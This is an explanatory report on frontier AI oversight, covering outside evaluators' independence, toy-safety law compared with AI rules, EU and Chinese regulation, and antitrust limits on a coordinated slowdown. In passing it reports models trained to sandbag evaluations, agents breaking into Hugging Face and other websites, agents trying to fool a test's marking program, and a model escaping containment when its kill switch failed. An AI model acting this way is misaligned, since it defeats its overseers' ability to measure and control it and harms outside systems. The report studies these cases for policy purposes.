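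Jordan Taylor and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). They trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team couldn't reliably tell these from honest models, even by examining their internals. Training the models on one correct answer brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the honest models, so it would have produced false alarms.

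Outsiders with access to a company's systems can find faults that testing a model would not reveal. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses at OpenAI in October, according to METR's *Updates*.

Even so, METR's six employees can't read everything. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked as though they might involve the internet. At one transcript a minute, the six employees would need almost 13 years of full-time work to read those. So they have to rely on AI too, and a model may overlook misbehaviour that it is prone to itself.

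METR is well funded for a nonprofit, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But a METR insider quoted in *The situation we are in* described evaluators as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. After its 2025 review of an Anthropic sabotage report, METR conceded that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust, and that its methods wouldn't hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

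Giving outside evaluators access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator with access to several companies would be an attractive target. In March, attackers stole one of the keys METR uses to access public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near misses.

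### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a pledge like Amodei's on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined assignment and receives the access OpenAI thinks it needs. Apollo, for example, has four months and a team of six to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

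OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. He has a point, because an employee can notice a problem that nobody asked about, such as agents probing Hugging Face two months before the main attack. An evaluator with a fixed assignment may never see the relevant logs.

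### How independent are they?

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its funding comes from foundations and individual donors, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does, however, get a significant amount of free use of the companies' models.

Critics worry more about friendships and careers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes that some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that METR shares a building with some of them. METR disclosed both facts. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself.

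*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a small field of evaluators in which the same people and donors keep turning up. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence. The standard covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they are assessing, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous four years.

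One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment published in November. METR disclosed this, but the answer to the standard's question about current employment was still "No". Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but doesn't show how much they should discount it. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of independence than its answers on a form, but METR still depends on the company for future access.

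Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially. Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, could easily meet the second condition. But the open letter's signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

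### What financial auditors learned

Financial auditors have a worse conflict of interest than METR, because the company they audit pays them. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which kept the system of companies paying their auditors but added several safeguards to it.

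| | Auditor of a listed American company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, under the supervision of independent directors | Donors |
| Jobs with the client | A one-year wait for top finance posts | AEF-1 asks only about current jobs |
| If the client ends the arrangement | The company must announce it and disclose disagreements | No comparable legal duty |
| Who checks the work | Inspectors who can read the auditor's files | Readers, who can't see redacted evidence |
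| What the work is measured against | Accounting and auditing standards | No settled standard |

A waiting period for jobs would be easy to copy, as would a duty to announce and explain the end of an evaluation. That duty would make it harder for a company to drop a critic quietly. Inspection could also ease the dispute over redactions. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers, but an outside inspector can read them. A government institute could likewise read the evidence METR had to leave out, without showing it to Anthropic's rivals.

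There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but checking an evaluator's view of a model's goals would be much harder than repeating a pollution reading.

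The largest difference from accounting is that an accountant checks figures against agreed rules, whereas Cotra thinks AI companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. For now, she wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and looking for evidence. An evaluator who only checked a company's claims would miss whatever the company had failed to consider.

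METR also can't halt anything. A financial auditor can't close a company either, but a listed company needs audited accounts, so an auditor's refusal to approve them has serious consequences. If METR objected to a release, Anthropic could go ahead and accept the bad publicity. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Unlike METR's staff, they are government officials with legal powers, but even they can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the problems but were too slow to make the bank fix them. A law that put evaluators inside AI companies would therefore need to specify who must act on their warnings and how soon.

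## Is frontier AI less regulated than children's toys?

Clark told the Bangkok panel that the toys he buys for his children are "regulated more" than the AI he works on. American toy law is public and specific, so his claim is easy to check for the United States. Europe and China have AI rules that America lacks, and the comparison has a different result there.

### What a toy maker has to do

The main American toy safety standard, ASTM F963, was voluntary for years. In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. The next year Congress passed a law that made the standard compulsory. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, enforces it.

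Suppose Clark buys a plastic stacking toy for his one-year-old. Before the toy went on sale, a laboratory had to test how it withstood rough handling, including ten drops from four and a half feet. The toy would fail if a piece came off and fit inside a cylinder about the size of a young child's throat. The plastic a child can touch may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead, and the law limits several chemicals that soften plastic.

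The maker has to have the toy tested by a laboratory that the CPSC has accepted. The maker or importer then issues a certificate that lists the rules the toy meets and names the laboratory. The maker has to have the toy tested again after any change in design or materials that could affect safety, and periodically even if nothing changes.

A company that learns of a serious hazard in a toy it has sold must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. Most recalls are voluntary, but the agency can order one after a hearing. It can also ask a court to seize an imminently dangerous product. Fines go up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Each toy can count as a separate violation, so a case involving 143 toys can reach the maximum.

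The government does not approve toys before they go on sale. Makers can start selling a toy once they have its test results and certificate. In this respect, toy law is less strict than what Amodei wants for AI, since he would let the government block a release.

Clark also told the panel that countries recognise one another's toy certificates, which is only partly right. The CPSC accepts results from laboratories in China and many other countries, but only for tests against American rules. A toy that meets the European rules still needs an American certificate. The European Union lets many makers test their own toys if they follow its standards. One laboratory can test a toy against both sets of rules, which saves money. But Clark wants many countries to accept a single result for an AI model, which toy makers haven't achieved for their products either.

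### The same questions for a frontier model

As of early December 2026, no federal statute sets safety requirements for frontier AI, so the right-hand column of this table relies heavily on California law.

| | Toy for a small child | Frontier model in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standard | ASTM F963 and limits on chemicals | None; California makes large developers write and follow their own |
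| Independent test before release | Required, at an accepted laboratory | Not required; California makes large developers disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| Certificate | Required for each product | None; California requires a published report |
| Reporting a danger | Within 24 hours | In California, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Recall | The CPSC can order one | No agency has a specific power to order one |
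| Maximum fine | $120,000 per violation, $17.15 million for a related series | $1 million per violation in California |

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, a stricter requirement than toy law places on prototypes.

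California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer decides what goes into the framework, and can weaken it later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under a similar law, a toy maker would choose the height for its own drop tests, and the state could fine it only for testing from a lower height than it had announced.

California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is more than eight times the federal maximum for one toy. But AI companies are much larger than toy companies. California's maximum is about ten minutes of sales for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, while the $17.15 million maximum for toys is about 30 hours of sales for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion.

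The July attack on Hugging Face exposes a gap in the reporting rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool a marking program during a hacking test. It is debatable whether OpenAI had to report that, whereas a toy maker must report a dangerous defect before anyone is hurt.

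New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and borrows much of California's approach. It shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's original version would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been much closer to toy law. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the act, and the final version dropped the ban.

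### Washington's objections to new rules

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following March, the White House (2026) sent Congress a national framework for AI that would stop states from regulating AI development. The White House also advised Congress against creating "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI. Existing agencies would regulate the uses of AI in their own fields, with the help of industry-led standards.

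The administration argues that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy, and that fifty different state laws would hold American companies back. This is a reasonable argument for a single national rule. Federal toy law generally prevents states from setting different standards for the same hazard, and few people mind, because toys must meet a real federal standard. The March framework would remove state rules on frontier safety without replacing them with a federal rule. The closest it comes to one is a request that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns.

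Trump's executive order of June 2026, with its 30-day preliminary review, went a little further. News reports differ on what the review involves, but whatever the order's wording, a president can use it to direct federal agencies and generally needs a law passed by Congress to fine a private company. Reviewers also have no agreed standard for what makes a model safe. Without a standard or the power to block a release, a review can give officials useful warning of what is coming, but a company that disagrees with them can release its model anyway.

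### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

The accord's title makes it sound narrower than it is. The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI. Clark's phrase "the literal superintelligence", which he used in Bangkok 17 days later, is therefore harder to interpret than it would have been in the summer. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, and no company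 has released anything like that.

The accord is very short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
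2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The clause on hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. Noovo Info's *IA de pointe* (2026), the French version of AFP's Bangkok story, reports that by October models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into dozens of websites. Because the controls apply during training, they could also cover a prototype that a company never plans to sell.

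The third layer looks like the independent test in toy law, but the company being audited chooses the standard. A toy laboratory measures lead against a limit that the maker didn't set, while an auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work as the company intends. If a company sets an alarm to go off only after a model has broken into ten outside systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works as intended. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so auditors may eventually have firmer standards to apply.

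The accord also has no enforcer. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the accord mentions no consequences for companies that break it. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Those present disagreed about what the accord was for. Trump compared it to a constitution. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) thinks Sacks treated the job as finished, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The text allows for Amodei's view, since it mentions that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually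 make sense, but it sets no date or condition for doing so.

Outside critics mostly wanted enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that self-regulation would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. A professional auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules for auditors would protect the public and also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Bullock had raised much the same worry about Anthropic's leaked bill.

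The history of toy law partly supports Amodei. ASTM F963 also began as a voluntary standard, and Congress could make it compulsory quickly because the tests already existed. But the standard had limits and procedures that a court could apply, while the accord has only general aims. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published shortly before the accord, warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability" if governments treat soft law as permanent.

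A few days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A group this senior could press companies to keep their commitments, but, like the accord, it has no safety statute to enforce.

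### Bills that would change this

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Developers would have to provide access to a new model 45 days before its release, much longer than the few days evaluators sometimes get now. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, blocked the bill. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked a separate AI bill from John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, so the dispute isn't simply between Democrats and Republicans.

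Both objections fit the senators' records. Cruz has argued for years that heavy regulation would help China overtake the United States, and in 2025 he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from existing federal rules. Paul is a libertarian who opposes most new federal powers. One senator's objection is also weak evidence of how the other 99 would vote.

Their strongest argument is that nobody yet knows what a good AI safety standard would contain. A law written too early could make companies spend time on the wrong tests, and a new agency might defend those tests long after they stopped being useful. But this is a better argument against fixed technical limits than against Warner's bill, because a government would learn which limits to set from access before release and prompt incident reports. Clark wants disclosure first for much the same reason.

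Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. That could happen if lawmakers define precursors by abilities that today's models have, such as writing their own code. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and repeated his demand for a pause and a ban.

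None of these bills has become law. Congress passed the strict law on toys within about a year of the 2007 recalls. Less than five months have passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so Congress isn't unusually slow yet.

### Can older laws do the job?

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, thinks people underrate the laws that already exist. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September she argued prosecutors don't need new laws to go after the chief executives of AI companies. One of her examples is a 1934 Supreme Court decision against a "race to the bottom".

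This description fits *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a case about sales to children. Keppel sold penny sweets in packs where a few pieces had a coin hidden inside, so buying one was a small gamble. Other sweet makers thought this was wrong but lost sales if they refused to copy it. The Court allowed the FTC to ban the practice as unfair competition, even though it wasn't a crime.

The precedent is relevant because the sweet makers were in much the same position as AI developers who say they would be more careful if their rivals were. Still, the FTC would have to show that a particular practice was unfair, and proving that a company cut its safety testing too far is harder than proving that a sweet contained a coin. The agency would also have to be willing to bring the case. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its earlier investigations in case they burdened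 AI innovation.

States can also sue developers without waiting for Congress to pass a frontier AI law, as Florida has done with OpenAI. A successful lawsuit can bring damages, a court order and the release of internal documents, and the threat of one gives every developer some reason to be careful. But courts usually get involved after the harm, and because there is no agreed standard of care for frontier AI, a judge has to decide whether a company was careless without one.

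The White House's March framework would still let states enforce general laws against AI developers, including laws on fraud and consumer protection. But it would stop states from penalising a developer when someone else uses its model unlawfully. For example, a state could sue a company for false advertising but might not be able to penalise it when a customer used its chatbot to commit a crime.

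Given these laws, Clark was exaggerating if he meant that AI companies operate outside the law. But the laws do little to narrow the gap between AI and toy regulation, because toy makers can also face lawsuits over dangerous products and FTC action over misleading advertisements, and they have to follow the toy safety rules as well.

### Europe can recall a model

The comparison is much weaker in the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

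Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

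European law is also becoming a little more specific about how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice under the Act, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the code, developers are normally expected to have independent evaluators test the riskiest models, and they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. A company can comply with the Act in another way, but it must convince the Commission that its method is good enough.

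Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed the summer's break-ins. The Commission had reportedly been asking the two companies since at least mid-October how they contain and test their models.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption seems to cover OpenAI's unreleased July prototype.

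The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that this describes a test that involved Hugging Face's servers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside one. The exemption is a weaker defence for models that were already on sale in Europe when they took part in an attack, because their developers had continuing duties to assess them and report serious incidents.

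If the lawyers are right, the strictest frontier AI law in force regulates products, as toy law does, and so doesn't cover harm to the public before a product is released. Such harm is possible only if the product can escape on its own.

### What China regulates

Clark was right that China doesn't oppose regulating AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to follow national rules for generative AI services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice this is close to a licence, because a company can't safely launch a major chatbot without doing it.

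China also has a test with a pass mark, like the tests for the children's toys in Clark's comparison. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, which list 31 risks, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

Most of those 31 risks have little to do with the dangers Clark describes. The list begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. A model could pass by avoiding politically sensitive answers and still be very good at breaking into other companies' computers.

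The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. They therefore wouldn't cover a Chinese laboratory running hacking tests on an unreleased prototype, though the laboratory would still have to obey China's general cybersecurity laws. A separate government framework, which China updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is guidance without penalties.

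China shows that a country can regulate AI and still build it. Its companies make the best open-weight models in the world (models that anyone can download and run) while following stricter rules on what those models may say than any American company does. But those rules are a poor example of the regulation Clark wants, and they don't show that China is ahead on frontier safety, if that is what he meant to suggest.

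### Where the comparison misleads

In the United States, Clark is right about what matters most to a customer, which is outside testing. The law requires someone outside the company to test a toy before a child gets it, against limits the company didn't set. No such requirement exists for frontier models, even in California. Clark also has a fair point about priorities, because the worst toy can hurt only the children who play with it, while a single model can reach millions of people and computers at once.

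But Clark makes the remedy sound easier than it is. Lead is poisonous in any toy and can be measured without changing the amount, whereas an AI model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and people can give it new tools after it passes. Toy law also sets precise limits because the CPSC could learn from decades of injuries to children who choked on small parts or swallowed lead, and nobody wants to wait for people to be harmed to get equivalent evidence about AI.

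Copying toy law would also leave out much of what worries Clark, because an AI model can do harm before its release, while a toy prototype kept in a locked room endangers nobody. A better comparison would be a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, where the rules cover the work and the building as well as anything that leaves it.

To recall a toy, a company has to find thousands of families and persuade them to send it back, but an AI company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer in minutes if its controls work. In a BBC interview published on 14 September, Clark asked whether the law should require every company to have a kill switch, and whether a third party should be able to verify it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*). He said that society "might want to eventually pass rules", and warned that leaving the industry largely unregulated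 meant "rolling dice with immense risks".

His question about verification soon seemed relevant. Later that month, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. A rule requiring companies to have such a switch would be easy to write, and inspectors could test the switch regularly, much as laboratories test toys. But the rule would not help with open-weight models, because developers cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded.

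## What stands in the way of a coordinated slowdown?

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States, Europe or China limits how fast a company may improve its AI models. A joint slowdown would therefore require agreements among the American companies and between the United States and China. Antitrust law may forbid the companies from making one, and neither government has a reliable way to check that the other is keeping its agreement.

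### When is a safety agreement illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans businesses from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good motives or results. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

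An agreement to slow AI could look like a limit on output. Suppose two companies each release a better model every six months for the same $20 subscription, then agree to release one a year. Their customers keep paying $20 but wait longer for improvements, and neither company has to worry about losing them to the other.

Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and only Congress could make an exception. AI companies that want to slow down together have almost the same argument, that competition pushes them to neglect safety.

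Antitrust law protects competition to innovate as well as competition on price. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting that they had done so.

An agreement on a safety standard is usually easier to defend. If companies agree on how to test whether a model will attack outside systems, customers can compare models more easily, and each company can still try to build a better one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources as useful forms of cooperation, but thinks the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial work.

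But companies can also use a standard to keep out a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared that a widely used American electrical code would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, and the proposal failed by four votes. The Supreme Court let a verdict against the largest steel conduit maker stand in 1988.

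As a rough guide:

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Tell each other how a model escaped from a test | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Agree on a shared test through an open process | Low |
| Agree not to release models that fail the test | Higher, because this keeps products off the market |
| Agree to wait 60 days before using each new model | High, because this directly limits speed |
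| Separately obey a waiting period set by law | Very low, because they have agreed nothing with each other |

Clark's request for common standards falls mostly in the safer rows of the table. The brake pedal he wanted in June is much riskier if companies build it themselves.

### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government to mediate between the companies or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that governments would have to permit the conversations but not join them.

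Altman agreed about pacing, but two days after the essay he said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. That position is reasonable for much of the safety work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies have more room to coordinate on it than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). An agreement about speed would be much riskier without an exemption or legislation.

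The day after Altman's statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages for a larger class of customers. If a jury found that ten million subscribers had each lost $10, the companies would owe $300 million.

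The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how they use the waiver request. They treat Amodei's question about whether coordination was lawful as proof that the companies knew what they were doing, and Altman's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They don't claim that the companies' safety worries are fake, and don't need to, because the engineers' sincere worries didn't protect them.

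The case still looks fairly weak. Two executives can say in public that AI should slow down without promising each other anything, and courts normally require more than similar statements or behaviour before they find an agreement. Lehane's remark is better evidence, but "working with" other companies could mean only sharing test results. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which may be hard because the companies kept releasing better models all autumn.

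Even a weak antitrust case gives a company's lawyers a reason to be cautious, and they were already cautious about a kind of cooperation much less controversial than a slowdown. Chinese developers have been training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that because of antitrust concerns its members had not even discussed how to counter this (Just Security, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*). They all want to stop it, so rivalry alone probably doesn't explain their silence.

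The lawsuit also makes it risky for AI companies to be open about their training. The training figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December help outsiders judge the proposals for common limits, but the plaintiffs would presumably treat their publication as another offer and acceptance. Anthropic's six-week training delay was legally safer because the company didn't make it conditional on what anyone else did.

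### Who could grant a waiver?

A president can't exempt companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it. Trump's signature on the White House Accord therefore doesn't protect the signatories if they use their regular meetings to agree on how fast to develop AI.

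Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, had already proposed an exemption. They introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would allow more than the conversations Amodei asked about, letting companies agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI to reduce certain risks, including weapons, loss of control and AI that dangerously improves itself.

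Before such a delay began, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict, but they wouldn't need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action had any other purpose.

That could be hard to prove. Suppose two companies delay their new models by two months to test them, and an executive at one writes in an email that the delay will also bring in more money from the old model. A court would have to decide whether profit was a substantial part of the delay's purpose. Even companies planning a sincere delay might hesitate, because they wouldn't know whether the exemption covered them until after someone sued.

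The bill is looser in other ways. The notices would be secret, so the public might never learn that the companies had agreed to slow down. The Justice Department could stop a sincere delay only by showing that it was likely to increase the risks overall, so a delay that cost customers a lot and achieved nothing could continue. A Just Security article by people who advised the sponsors' offices on the bill says its safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That is probably true of open price-fixing, but less clearly true of useless delays.

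Senators at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration has shown little enthusiasm for the idea. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions and new regulations at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, but it is unlikely to have encouraged companies hoping for a favourable letter from his agency.

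### What the antitrust experts preferred

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Most respondents in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

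These views come from a small, selected group, but their worry about exemptions is reasonable. Congress could easily write an exemption that suits today's companies and leave it in place long after the technology has changed. Agencies can withdraw guidance much more quickly than Congress can repeal an exemption.

But guidance wouldn't stop the one existing lawsuit. A Justice Department letter covers only what the department itself will do, so private customers can still sue. Such letters also often take months. When companies were afraid to share information about cyberattacks, the agencies issued reassuring guidance in April 2014, but Congress still found it necessary to pass a law in December 2015.

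Companies that operate in Europe would also have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Constantin notes that Europe's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

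One of the Chamber's respondents wanted regulation that sets the rules in advance instead of an exemption, which seems the best answer. If Congress set a waiting period for new models, companies could slow down without making agreements with each other, and those that didn't want to slow down would have to do so too. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law, since the courts generally protect joint appeals to government. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private slowdown but a much smaller one to the binding rules Clark asked for in Bangkok.

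### Washington and Beijing

American law can't slow a Chinese developer. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The appeal says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

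The petition doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the ability to slow down later rather than a pause. That probably helps explain why so many people from rival companies could sign it, including some who would disagree about when to slow down.

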